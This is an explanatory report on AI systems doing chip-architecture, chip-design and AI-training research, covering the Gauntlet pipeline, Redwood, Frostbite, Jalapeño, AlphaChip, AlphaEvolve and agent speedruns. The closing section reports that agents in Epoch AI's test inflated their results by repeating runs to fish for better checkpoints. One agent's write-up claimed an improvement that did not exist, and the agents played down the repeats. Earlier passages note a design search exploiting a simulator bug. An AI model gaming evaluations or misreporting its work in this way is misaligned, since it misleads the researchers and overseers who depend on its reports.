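Sankaralingam's more distinctive claim is that architecture lacks good questions, not solutions. His main example is the hardware that runs language models. A model first reads the user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation, and then writes the answer, which mostly involves waiting for memory. Using a different kind of chip for each phase could let the hardware process 1.8 to 2.5 times as much, yet for years the whole industry built one kind for both. He thinks the solution was almost obvious once someone asked the question, and that researchers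 asked it years late. The example supports his view of human researchers, but it isn't evidence that an AI would have asked sooner.

To test whether AI can supply the solutions, he built a set of AI pipelines called the Gauntlet. It works on recent papers from two leading architecture conferences, ISCA 2025 and HPCA 2026:

1. A language model reads the first three pages of a paper and describes the problem without the solution.
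2. A model that sees only this description proposes five mechanisms, meaning specific pieces of hardware and rules for using them.
3. Another model reads the full paper and judges whether each proposal matches the published mechanism and whether it is good enough for a leading conference.
4. The system invents three new problems that follow from each one it has solved.

Sankaralingam reports 475 proposals for 95 papers. Each proposal took 10 to 20 minutes. The judge found that 232 matched the published mechanism and another 239 were different but viable. The model's training data ended in May 2025, so it should not have seen the papers, apart from early versions posted online. The matches are impressive if they are as close as he reports, down to the layout of tables in the hardware.

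### Problems with the test

The totals in the paper do not agree. Sankaralingam reports a 95% success rate, but his 232 matches and 239 alternatives add up to 471 successes out of 475, which is 99%. He reports two flawed proposals, which leaves two unaccounted for. In one place he counts 85 papers, although the two conferences contributed 78 and 17, a total of 95. Elsewhere he describes 165 runs, of which 32% were rediscoveries and 64% were alternatives. Some figures may be left over from an earlier, smaller round. The errors don't change the broad result, but they make it hard to know exactly what he ran.

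The problem description may also give away part of the answer. The first pages of a paper usually outline the solution and describe the problem in a way that leads up to it. Sankaralingam had the solutions removed and checked every description by hand, but each one still included the observed symptom and why simple remedies fail. If researchers spent months working out that a cache fails because it treats two kinds of data alike, a reader who is told this can quickly propose treating them differently. Sankaralingam would partly accept this, because he believes that finding the problem is the hard part. But that means people gave the AI the most valuable part of each project.

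The judge is a greater weakness. A proposal counted as a success only if the judge considered it worthy of a top conference, and almost all passed. Real conferences, including ICLR, are much stricter. Sankaralingam writes that all the experiments used Claude Opus 4.5, so the same model apparently wrote and judged the proposals. He reports no test of whether the judge could pick out proposals that experts knew to be bad. He says the 232 matches reproduced the exact published mechanism, but the judge's instructions also allowed a different design to count as a match if it used the same insight.

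The most important limitation is that "viable" means only that a language model approved a written description. Nobody in this experiment simulated the 239 alternatives to see whether they made a processor faster. This can matter a lot, since about half of the prefetchers in the first stage of ArchAgent's second version brought no improvement when simulated. Sankaralingam also promises evidence of designs two to three times better than human ones, but none of his experiments compares the speed of AI and human designs.

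In the introduction, he mentions a blind evaluation in which judges rated AI ideas about as highly as leading published work. He gives no method, number of judges or scores, so the claim adds little to the case.

The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that a language model can quickly write down plausible mechanisms for a problem that people have described well, sometimes including the one that specialists chose. The claim that questions are now the scarce resource also needs evidence about whether AI can find good ones. The fourth step of the Gauntlet, which invents new problems, could have provided that evidence, but Sankaralingam reports no assessment of the quality of those problems.

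### An idea factory and a date

Sankaralingam proposes turning the Gauntlet into an "automated idea factory". Each week, it would start with 10,000 candidate designs. Language models would cut these to 2,000 through quick reasoning, and a panel of AI critics would cut those to 500. Of these, 100 would go on to a simple mathematical model, 20 to a purpose-built simulator and 5 to an established simulator. One or two would move towards a product. The factory would then use measurements from deployed chips to correct the models and find new problems.

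He describes this week in the present tense, but he tested only parts of the process and reports no complete run. Besides the 475 proposals, his systems turned published papers into working performance models in under 20 minutes each. Claude also added nine published techniques to ChampSim in 10 to 20 minutes each, work that he says used to take a doctoral student months. If this also works for new ideas, it removes a real obstacle to testing them.

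After the code is written, someone still has to run the simulation and decide whether to trust it. Sankaralingam writes in the paper that quantitative evaluation "is no longer the bottleneck", but in a summary on the SIGARCH blog he calls evaluation "the new bottleneck". The two statements are consistent only if the first is about writing the tests and the second is about running enough accurate ones.

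The first two stages of the factory carry the most risk, because they discard 95% of the designs before their speed is calculated. Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 designs each week are excellent. If the language models choose no better than chance, only one in 20 survives, so an excellent design reaches the mathematical models once every two weeks on average. If the language models can recognise quality, most of the 10 survive. Results from ArchEval and the TASTE test of research proposals give little reason to assume that they can, though neither tested this exact task.

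Sankaralingam predicts that within two years, or by April 2028, purely human research in architecture will be "as obsolete as human chess players competing against engines". His more specific forecasts are less certain:

- He gives a 70% chance that, within two years, most new architecture papers will get their central ideas from machine learning methods.
- He gives a 65% chance that, within the same period, at least one paper will describe an AI that invents a new architecture and takes it from the intended workload to tape-out, with people setting only the goals and constraints.
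- He gives a 50% chance that at least one major chip company will replace its traditional architecture teams with groups that build and run such AI systems.

His estimate implies a 30% chance that most papers in 2028 will still have human ideas at their centre, which is hard to reconcile with the comparison to chess. He also admits that the first forecast may be difficult to check if researchers don't disclose how they used AI.

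### What other architects think

Vijay Janapa Reddi of Harvard University objected on the SIGARCH blog in July 2026 that AlphaZero could change only its strategy, because the rules of the game were fixed. An AI that designs processors may also be able to influence the test programs, the simulator and the score. His example is ArchAgent, which produced both the genuine Policy31 and the broken Policy12. A reviewer who saw only their scores could not have told which one was broken, and the team caught the error only by inspecting the policy.

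Reddi is open to automated design, but he wants each AI-assisted result to come with a short record of what the AI could see and change, how it used the simulator's feedback, which designs failed and why, and who made the final decision. Because authors could leave out inconvenient failures, he also asks for at least one test outside the search, such as on new programs or in a second simulator. The prefetchers from ArchAgent v2 passed a test on new programs. The policies from the original ArchAgent were not given such a test, and the Gauntlet's proposals were not tested in a simulator at all.

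Sankaralingam anticipated part of this objection. He accepts the criticism that a search can exploit errors in its evaluator, and hopes to correct those errors with measurements from real chips. But he acknowledges that no measurements of the first chip would exist while it was being designed. Later corrections would arrive only as fast as a company can manufacture chips and put them to use.

Other leading architects share some of his optimism. In April, Jeff Dean of Google and David Patterson of Google and Berkeley led a discussion among 20 participants about how computer systems might improve 10,000-fold. As Reddi summarises their view, the improvement would come from several gains multiplied together, including one from AI that automates hardware design. Interest is also high at conferences. Reddi reports that two workshops on AI and architecture at ISCA 2026 each drew well over a hundred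 people and had standing room only by the end.

The architects disagree most about what people will still do. Sankaralingam expects people to set goals, define constraints and find problems, while machines invent the mechanisms. Skarlatos thinks people will still choose the basic design that the AI refines, and that they must be able to explain why the result works. The experiments so far are closer to Skarlatos's description, since both versions of ArchAgent started from the best human designs or a strong human baseline. That doesn't rule out Sankaralingam's forecast, because the first ArchAgent used models from 2025 and much stronger ones are now available.

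They agree that better evaluation is urgent. Skarlatos wants area, power and timing to count in the score from the start, so that a search does not spend weeks on a design that engineers later reject. Contests for human designers have begun to count some of these factors too. The latest branch prediction championship, which SIGARCH (2026) covered in August, judged designs on performance adjusted for energy use. A policy that performs well in ChampSim is a few hundred lines of C++, and someone has to turn it into a circuit before it can speed up a computer.

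## From a new design to a working chip

Once engineers have turned a new cache policy into a circuit, they still have to check it, lay it out and have a factory make it. According to TechTime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved*, an advanced chip usually takes 18 to 24 months to develop, and often longer, before manufacturing begins. (An ASIC is a chip built for a particular kind of task.) AI can shorten this stage considerably, but it can do much less to shorten the time between tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, and the chip's first use in a data centre.

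### The stages and how long they take

The circuit begins as RTL code. An architect's specification might require a cache to count how often a program uses each item. The RTL engineer decides how many bits each counter has, on which clock cycle it changes, and what happens when two requests for the same item arrive together.

Verification, the search for mistakes in that code, starts as soon as there is something to test. Engineers simulate the circuit on many inputs and compare its behaviour with the specification. They cannot test every input, because even a circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 of them. So they also use formal tools, which prove that a property holds for all inputs. To track how thorough the tests are, they measure coverage, the share of the code and of a list of situations that the tests have exercised. Mistakes still get through. In a 2024 survey by Siemens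 and the Wilson Research Group, only 14% of chip projects succeeded with the first version they manufactured.

Design software then produces the layout. A signal has to arrive within one tick of the clock, so if a path is too slow, engineers move the blocks or go back and change the RTL. Google researchers wrote in *Nature* in 2021 that just deciding where to put the large blocks had taken engineers months.

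After tape-out, the factory makes masks, which work like stencils for each layer, and builds the chips on a silicon wafer in hundreds of steps. The American Semiconductor Industry Association said in 2021 that this takes about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. Packaging and testing add about six weeks. Packaging connects the chip to the outside world and, in an AI chip, to its memory. OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, appears to have one large computing chip surrounded by six modules of high-bandwidth memory in the same package, according to Tom's Hardware.

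Engineers test the first samples in a laboratory for faults that the simulations missed, and adapt the software. They also have to qualify the chip for production, which includes running it under stress for long periods. Then they have to mount it on boards and install the boards in racks, in a data centre with enough power and cooling.

Everything before tape-out is work on code and files, and programs do much of the checking, so research agents can take part in all of it. After tape-out, AI can help diagnose faults and write software, but making the wafers and running the stress tests takes just as long when an AI designed the chip.

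### Redwood: from specification to circuit in two weeks

In August 2026, Architect Labs, a start-up in Palo Alto, announced Redwood, an accelerator for running AI models in robots, drones and other devices with limited power. Two people wrote the specification. The company's AI system then wrote all the RTL, the tests, the formal verification and the software needed to run AI models on the chip in under two weeks. The tests reached more than 95% coverage in every block.

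Redwood runs language models such as Qwen on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Architect Labs reports finding no bugs when it moved the first version from simulation to the FPGA. Running a language model is a harder test than a simulation in ChampSim, which never calculates a program's results. A circuit that lost data, as ArchAgent's Policy12 would have done, would probably make the model produce nonsense.

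Tests on an FPGA cannot directly measure the manufactured chip's speed or power use. Architect Labs projects from FPGA measurements that Redwood would have 1.75 times the throughput of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano at 1.9 times lower power if Samsung made it with a similar process. Together, these figures imply about 3.3 times the performance per watt (the company gives 3.4). The company's headline that Redwood "outperforms" the Jetson is premature, because Redwood's figures are projections while the Jetson's come from a real product.

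Architect Labs also reports that it can regenerate, verify and redeploy the hardware in under 48 hours after any change to the specification. The exception is tests of the whole chip, which are limited by how long the design tools take to run. Once an AI writes RTL this quickly, faster verification tools may save more time than a faster AI.

### Frostbite: an architecture devised by AI

People supplied Redwood's architecture. Architect Labs left the architecture to AI as well for its next chip, a general-purpose processor called Frostbite. The company's *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) describes how agents worked on everything from the instruction set and the compiler to the final layout.

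People chose what the processor should be good at by selecting 25 test programs, including sorting, encryption and decompression, and let the agents use ten of them to tune the design. The agents read research papers, compared ideas in simple Python models and wrote a 141-page description of one concept. Many of its numbers turned out to be badly wrong once the first RTL existed. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) reports that the team deleted the document, and that agents then proposed changes in parallel and tested each one on a fast software model of the whole chip. *AI Designed a CPU From Scratch* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they considered 58 design ideas and kept 37.

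They settled on interaction nets, a concept that dates from 1990. An ordinary processor receives a list of instructions and has to work out, while it runs, which ones depend on each other. An interaction net represents the program as a graph, a set of nodes whose links show the dependencies. To calculate (2 + 3) × (4 + 5), the hardware can do both additions at once because neither depends on the other's result, but it has to finish both before it can multiply.

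Each step of the calculation replaces a pair of linked nodes with a new piece of graph. Each node has only one connection that can form such a pair, so it can't belong to two at once. The hardware can therefore process the pairs in any order, or all together, and get the same answer.

Architect Labs gives the example of placing five queens on a five-by-five chessboard. The net takes 3,183 steps, but the longest chain of steps that must run in order is only 262. On average, about 12 steps are ready at any moment, and the programmer doesn't have to do anything to run them in parallel. Each value also has a single owner, so it can stay in a small memory near where the chip uses it. A conventional processor with many cores uses area and power to keep the cores' copies of shared data consistent.

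Frostbite consists of small processing tiles. An idle tile takes work from a busy neighbour, or powers down if no neighbour has any to spare. This feature emerged during the search without anyone asking for it.

In tests before manufacture, a cluster of four tiles achieved 4.59 times the performance per watt of the comparison core across all 25 programs. The ratio was 6.02 on the ten programs used for tuning and 3.83 on the other 15. The lower figure is the better guide to new programs, although some of those 15 resemble the programs used for tuning. For example, the agents tuned the design on mergesort, and the final test included quicksort, another sorting method. Three of the standard test programs were 64 times smaller than usual, so the results are weak evidence of how the design would perform on programs that need a lot of memory.

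Architect Labs calls the comparison core a modern "superscalar" processor, meaning it can start several instructions in one tick. The company won't name the core, for legal reasons. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (TechSpot and Downing, 2026) adds that it is an in-order core, which starts instructions in the order the program lists them. Phones use small cores of this type for background tasks, while faster processors look ahead for instructions that are ready. Small cores are usually slow but use little power, so a large gain in performance per watt over one would be impressive, but it would not show that Frostbite could match a fast server processor.

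Nobody has manufactured Frostbite, and its power figures come from models. It also can't run existing software, because programs must be written in Vine, a language from the start-up Tendrils Compute. Earlier in 2026, an agent from another start-up, Verkor.io, took 12 hours to design a processor for RISC-V, an open instruction set that already has software, so that processor doesn't have this problem.

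Frostbite comes close to fulfilling Sankaralingam's forecast of an AI that takes a new architecture to tape-out. It has a finished layout but has not been taped out, and its central idea came from the literature. It still goes further than ArchAgent, which began with the best human design and improved it.

### Jalapeño

OpenAI's Jalapeño chip already exists in silicon. OpenAI (2026) unveiled it in June with the chip company Broadcom. The chip is for inference, which means running finished AI models rather than training new ones. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design, Broadcom turned it into silicon, and Celestica worked on the boards and racks.

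The partners took nine months to get from the initial design to tape-out, about half the usual time. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months to tape-out from mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team. That puts tape-out in about October or November 2025. Engineers were running AI models on samples by June 2026, and in August OpenAI planned to start using the chip in its data centres by the end of the year. If it does, the stages after tape-out will have taken about 13 months, compared with nine for the design.

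AI was only one reason for the fast design. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* gives much of the credit to Broadcom's long experience with custom chips and packaging, and Shan and colleagues also mention OpenAI's spending, its pragmatic decisions and a very good team. Jouppi and colleagues reported in 2017 that Google had designed, verified, built and deployed its first AI chip in 15 months, before AI could write RTL. That chip was much simpler than Jalapeño, so AI may still have made a large difference, but the nine-month schedule alone doesn't prove it.

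The better evidence concerns specific circuits. *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, details the account OpenAI published in November of what its models had changed. OpenAI had used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on the design since early 2025. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. A redesigned adder saved about as much area and was no slower. OpenAI estimates that the models' suggestions reduced the area of the logic cells by about 13% in the units that process lists of numbers and 10% in those that multiply tables of numbers. Tests on the manufactured chip confirmed the improvements.

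These percentages apply to parts of the chip. If the logic for multiplying tables filled 30% of a chip, making it 10% smaller would free 3% of the chip's area.

The finished chip performs well. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares it with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 on three publicly available models. At peak throughput, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt, based on each chip's official power rating, and it also responded faster. Shan and colleagues watched test runs in OpenAI's laboratory, but the numbers came from OpenAI. They think Nvidia's newer Rubin chips would be a fairer comparison because they use the same generation of memory as Jalapeño. In their analysis of Nvidia's claims, a Rubin system does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as a GB200 system. That figure comes from different tests, so it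 doesn't show whether Rubin is better than Jalapeño. But Rubin was already reaching customers in August, when OpenAI had only engineering samples, and a new chip can lose much of its lead in the months between tape-out and installation.

### AMD and Synopsys

OpenAI has also worked with AMD, using its models to rewrite the RTL of important blocks in AMD's flagship graphics processor, which engineers had already optimised heavily. The best result for individual blocks was a 14% improvement in PPA, the usual combined score for power, performance and area, according to 凤凰网. Ferreira (2026), in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, gives the impression that the whole design improved by that much. In blocks of AMD's next flagship CPU, the gains were below 10%.

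OpenAI says the work on the graphics processor achieved about a year of normal progress in under five months, which makes one part of the design work roughly 2.4 times as fast. That figure depends on an estimate of what engineers would have achieved in a year, but AMD evidently trusts the results enough to have included some of the changes in chips it recently sent for manufacture. It plans to use others in later versions.

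RTL optimisation suits AI because software can evaluate the results unusually well. After a model rewrites a circuit, tools from Synopsys, a leading supplier of chip-design software, check whether the new version still does what the old one did and estimate its power, speed and area. A design that gains speed by dropping a necessary function should therefore fail the check.

The evaluator is weaker when an AI designs a processor from scratch, because there is no old version to compare it with. OpenAI tested five models on two small open-source RISC-V processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex, in 9,881 scored runs. The models either improved existing RTL or wrote new RTL from a text specification. GPT-6.2 Astra was the best at improving both processors, and on PicoRV32 its average score was about twice that of GPT-6 Astra. All five models scored higher when they wrote new RTL, but OpenAI cautions that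 this task let them leave out features such as performance counters and some instructions. It says future tests need stricter requirements, area limits and timing checks based on the physical design.

OpenAI and Synopsys are training a specialised model, GPT-Synopsys, to operate chip-design tools itself, as Uko (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*. If the model works well, an agent could take a change from the RTL through verification and layout without waiting for an engineer at each step.

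### AlphaChip and the dispute over layout

Google has used AI for layout for longer, and researchers have argued about the results for years. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, a 2021 *Nature* paper by Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues, presented a neural network that places a chip's large blocks one at a time on an empty rectangle. A program estimates how much wire the layout needs and how crowded it is, and the network gets a higher reward when both are lower. Over many attempts, it learns which placements work, and practice on earlier chips is supposed to help it with new ones. The paper reported that the method took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human engineers. Google named the method AlphaChip in 2024 and has used it for several generations of its AI chips.

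Critics compared the method with other software instead of with people. Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt it using code Google had released, and reported in 2023 that a commercial tool and simulated annealing often did better. Simulated annealing is a decades-old method that makes random changes and gradually becomes stricter about accepting bad ones. Igor Markov, a chip-design specialist at Synopsys, argued in *Communications of the ACM* in 2024 that the *Nature* paper lacked the details needed to reproduce it and had used weak comparisons.

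Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied the same year in *That Chip Has Sailed*. They objected that Kahng's group had departed from the published method by skipping the practice on earlier chips, using far less computing power and stopping training too soon. They also pointed out that Markov's employer sells competing tools. *Nature* investigated the original paper and let it stand with an addendum.

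AlphaChip is meant to learn from practice beforehand, so a test that skips this step is seriously flawed. In the critics' defence, the instructions for Google's released code had said that training from scratch gave comparable results on an example chip. Google's repeated use of AlphaChip suggests that it works well enough for its engineers, but outsiders can't repeat the comparison on Google's designs because they are confidential.

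The dispute matters less for the pace of chip development than for the method's reputation. The rival programs are also much faster than manual placement, which takes months, so placement can take less time whichever side is right.

### How much time faster design saves

Suppose a chip takes 30 months from the start of design to its first use, and design takes 12 of those months. If AI cuts design to half a month, the whole cycle falls to 18.5 months, a speed-up of 1.6. By Amdahl's law, even instant design would raise the speed-up only to 1.67.

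The dates for Jalapeño give nearly the same result. The last row of the table combines the middle of TechTime's range for an ordinary project with Jalapeño's 13 months after tape-out:

| Project | Months to tape-out | Months from tape-out to first use | Total | Total with half a month of design | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 12 | 18 | 30 | 18.5 | 1.6 |
| Jalapeño (approximate) | 9 | 13 | 22 | 13.5 | 1.6 |
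| Ordinary project (estimate) | 21 | 13 | 34 | 13.5 | 2.5 |

Half a month is optimistic for a large chip. Redwood took about that long, but people had already written its specification, and it has not gone through the final preparation for manufacturing.

AI could save more time by preventing mistakes. A fault that forces a second round of manufacturing could add up to 26 weeks, or about six months, based on the Semiconductor Industry Association's figures. If the 18 months after tape-out in the illustration include one such repeat and better verification prevents it, the cycle falls to 12.5 months and the speed-up rises from 1.6 to 2.4.

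Faster design also lets a company decide later what the chip should do. In the illustration, engineers would make that decision 18.5 months before the chip goes into use instead of 30. AI models change a lot in a year, so a chip specified later is more likely to suit the models it has to run.

Companies can release chips more often than these totals suggest, because they work on several generations at once. In August, before Jalapeño had entered service, OpenAI was far into developing its successor and had started to plan a third generation. But engineers must settle much of the second design before they know how the first performs in everyday use.

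### Shortages of parts and power

A company with a finished design still has to compete for manufacturing capacity and parts. In its November 2026 *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency lists shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment, and delays in connecting to the grid, among the limits on data centre growth. Asianet Newsable's report on the findings, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, adds that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what their grids can now support.

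Designing chips faster does not directly relieve these shortages. If packaging plants are full, a company that finishes its design six months early can switch to the better chip sooner, but it cannot make more chips. A more efficient design helps most where electricity is the limit. A data centre with a fixed power supply can do 1.5 times as much work with chips that do 1.5 times as much per watt, as long as its other equipment uses no more power than before.

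The need for memory is harder to reduce with better circuits. If Jalapeño needs six memory modules, shrinking its multipliers by 15% does not reduce that number. OpenAI also plans to keep buying accelerators from Nvidia and other suppliers, whose leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory too.

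## AI research on the software that AI runs on

A company that can't get more memory modules or electricity can still get more work out of its existing chips by improving its software, which doesn't require a factory. Engineers can copy a faster program to every machine in a data centre within days and restore the old one if the new one causes problems, whereas they can't undo a change to a circuit after tape-out.

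How soon an improvement helps depends on what it changes. Faster low-level code does the same calculation in less time, so a company can use it for the models it already has. A better training method helps only when the company next trains a model. A new neural network architecture usually requires training a new model from scratch and rewriting the code that runs it.

Faster code is easier to test than a new training method or architecture, because an engineer can compare its output with that of the old code. Testing a training method or an architecture requires training models. These are nearly always far smaller than the models companies sell, because training large ones is expensive. An improvement found in small models is worth little unless it carries over to large ones.

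### Faster code for existing chips

The best-documented gains of this kind come from AlphaEvolve, the evolutionary coding agent inside ArchAgent. A kernel is a small program that does one heavy calculation on an AI chip, and a TPU is Google's own AI chip. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* reported the following results in May 2025.

| What AlphaEvolve improved | Reported result |
|---|---|
| The rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity |
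| A kernel that multiplies tables of numbers for Gemini | Kernel 23% faster, Gemini's training time 1% shorter |
| FlashAttention, a kernel used in most language models | Up to 32.5% faster |
| A multiplication circuit for a future TPU | Removes unnecessary bits |

The first result deals with a packing problem. If a machine has run out of memory, its idle processors are useless, because no further job fits. AlphaEvolve's rule gives each machine a score for each waiting job. Let c be the share of the machine's free processing power that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. Then

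score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c)

and the job tends to go to the machine with the highest score. The last two terms do least damage when c and m are equal, so the rule favours machines where the job would use up both resources at the same rate. A machine where the job takes 20% of each scores −2.4. One where it takes 10% of the processing power and 40% of the memory scores −4.75.

According to the *AlphaEvolve* white paper, the search used a simulator based on past workloads. Google then tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not seen, deployed it everywhere, and measured about the same gain on the real machines. On a million identical machines, a 0.7% gain is equivalent to adding 7,000 more. These results are stronger evidence than the first ArchAgent study had for its cache policies.

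The kernel result illustrates how a large gain shrinks on its way to the whole system. A chip multiplies large tables in smaller tiles that fit into its fast memory, and AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the tile sizes, using timings on real TPUs. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 1/1.23 of its old time, a saving of 18.7%. If that shortened the whole training run by 1%, the kernel must originally have taken up a share p of the run such that

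p × 0.187 = 0.01, so p ≈ 0.053

The kernel therefore took about 5% of the training time, and by Amdahl's law even an infinitely fast version would have saved only that 5%. Google gave no comparable figure for FlashAttention. If FlashAttention took 10% of a model's running time, making it 32.5% faster would save about 2.5% of the total.

Thirty improvements that each cut training time by 1% would together cut it by 26%. A company could plausibly find that many, since Google DeepMind reports that the search reduced the work of optimising a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments.

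The table also lets us compare software with hardware directly. In May 2025 the scheduling rule had been in use for more than a year, while the new circuit had not yet been built into a chip. A year later, in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Jeff Dean described a circuit, apparently the same one, as part of the silicon of the next generation of TPUs.

AlphaEvolve became a regular tool for TPU design. It also reduced by 20% the extra data that Spanner, Google's database, writes to storage for each request. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models, and the software company Schrödinger used it to make a model of the forces between atoms train and run about four times as fast. Vendors pick their best customer stories, so these results are not typical. But they suggest that code can be improved much more when specialists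 have not already spent years optimizing it.

Google's own programs have much less room for improvement. In *AI-PROPELLER*, Ananda, Gupta and Grossman (2026) used AlphaEvolve to reorder the pieces of a program in memory so that the processor finds the next piece sooner. This improved performance by between 0.23% and 1.6% on programs that existing tools had already optimised, including some that run across whole data centres. They timed each version on real hardware, which rules out the kind of simulator bug that affected ArchAgent.

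Google measured the gains from its scheduling rule and Gemini kernel at full scale, so it hardly matters here whether results from small models carry over to large ones. The gains may not carry over to new hardware, though. The best tile size depends on how much fast memory a chip has, so the next TPU may need a new rule for choosing it. Having to search again is a minor drawback if the search takes only days.

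### Autoresearch

Better training methods could bring larger gains, because they affect the whole training run and not just 5% of it. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, let a coding agent experiment with the training code of nanochat, a small language model he had already tuned by hand. The agent repeatedly changed the code, trained the model briefly, and kept the change if the model predicted text better. Fortune (2026) reports that it ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements.

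Karpathy then applied all 20 improvements to a larger version of the model. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent had worked on a network with 12 layers, and the larger one had 24. The time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, an average of about 0.6% per improvement. Karpathy later reported that a second round cut the time to 1.65 hours, after he had pointed the agent to another project for ideas.

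This is evidence of carry-over, but only to a model twice as deep, and both models are tiny by 2026 standards. It is also unclear how much of this counts as ambitious research, since software for tuning settings has existed for decades. An agent that can rewrite the code does have more options than that software.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The other project was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model has 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. The contest is useful because AI results can be compared with a long history of human ones. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. The contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up, or about 4.6%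 per record.

METR, with help from Claude Code, sorted the records by how deep the idea was. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as switching to a newly released software library, account for a factor of about 21, and deeper ideas multiply that by only about 1.5. Most of the gain also came from ideas that originated outside the contest. Imported ideas contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6. A diligent but unoriginal agent could therefore make a lot of progress, at least until it has used up what others have published.

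Four of the 77 records credit an AI system, each alongside a person. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, but many recent human records were no deeper. Nobody disclosed how many attempts had failed. One of the systems, Station, found that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

Agents have improved a great deal at this kind of task. In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* asked them only to reproduce 19 of the human records, and they struggled even with detailed hints. In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. The agents had no internet access and started from a method that needed 3,290 steps. The human record was 2,600. These are some of the best runs:

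| Model | Steps needed | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% |

The spread from 8% to 82% is far too large to be luck, but small differences in the table mean little, because two runs of the same model were typically 54 steps apart after a day. The figures also overstate how well a typical run does, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising.

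Almost all the models proposed the same good ideas, but the stronger ones ran better experiments. Weak models dropped an idea after one unlucky run, or attributed a crash to the idea when their own code had caused it. Strong models repeated borderline tests and retried rejected ideas after the rest of the method had changed. Fable 5 began testing combinations of two changes that each made results worse alone but improved them together. Kimi K3 removed two mechanisms that had helped it set an earlier record, after a new mechanism made them useless.

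No run produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect can't tell whether the contest or the models caused this, and is not strongly convinced that methods found this way would work for training a real product.

One idea from the speedrun that a person came up with, Muon, did carry over to much larger models. Muon set the third record. It is an optimiser, the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters, and it evens out each table of changes so that a few directions don't dominate. METR notes that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 both adopted it. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, roughly 8,000 times as many as the speedrun model. Its developer, Moonshot AI, had to add a safeguard because some values inside the network grew out of control at that size.

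Muon's savings on large models are less certain. Moonshot AI reported in 2025 that Muon needed only about half the computing of the standard optimiser. Later that year, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, a paper from Stanford, compared carefully tuned optimisers. The advantage of the best ones, including Muon, fell from 1.4 times on models with 100 million parameters to 1.1 times on models with 1.2 billion. If that is right, a contest on a 124-million-parameter model overstates how much computing its winning methods would save on larger models.

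### Epoch AI's test of invention

Prime Intellect's agents could get far with ideas they already knew. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test designed by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, in which known ideas would not be enough. The agent had to invent a training method that would match a recent human one it had never seen.

The hidden method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO, from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). It is used in post-training, the stage in which a model that can already predict text learns to do tasks such as programming. In the usual method, the model attempts a task and learns only whether it succeeded. If a 200-line program crashes, every line is penalized equally, even though the error message often identifies the faulty one. SDPO shows the model its failed attempt together with the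 error message and records how likely the model now finds each word of the attempt. It then trains the model to make similar predictions without the message, so the model learns from its own predictions and gets separate feedback on each word.

Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method as a baseline and 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each. The models had to do everything from the first idea to the final write-up, without internet access. Each model's score was the share of SDPO's improvement over the baseline that it achieved.

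Sol reached 35% on a generous reading, apparently by copying earlier methods it had access to. Its method also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after equal training time and left out gains that went against the spirit of the task, Sol's figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although its write-up reported one.

Both agents had also inflated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best. If ten identical runs differ only by chance, the best will on average look about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one. The agents' notes show that they understood this. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both agents also described their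 mechanisms at length, although these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work they were based on.

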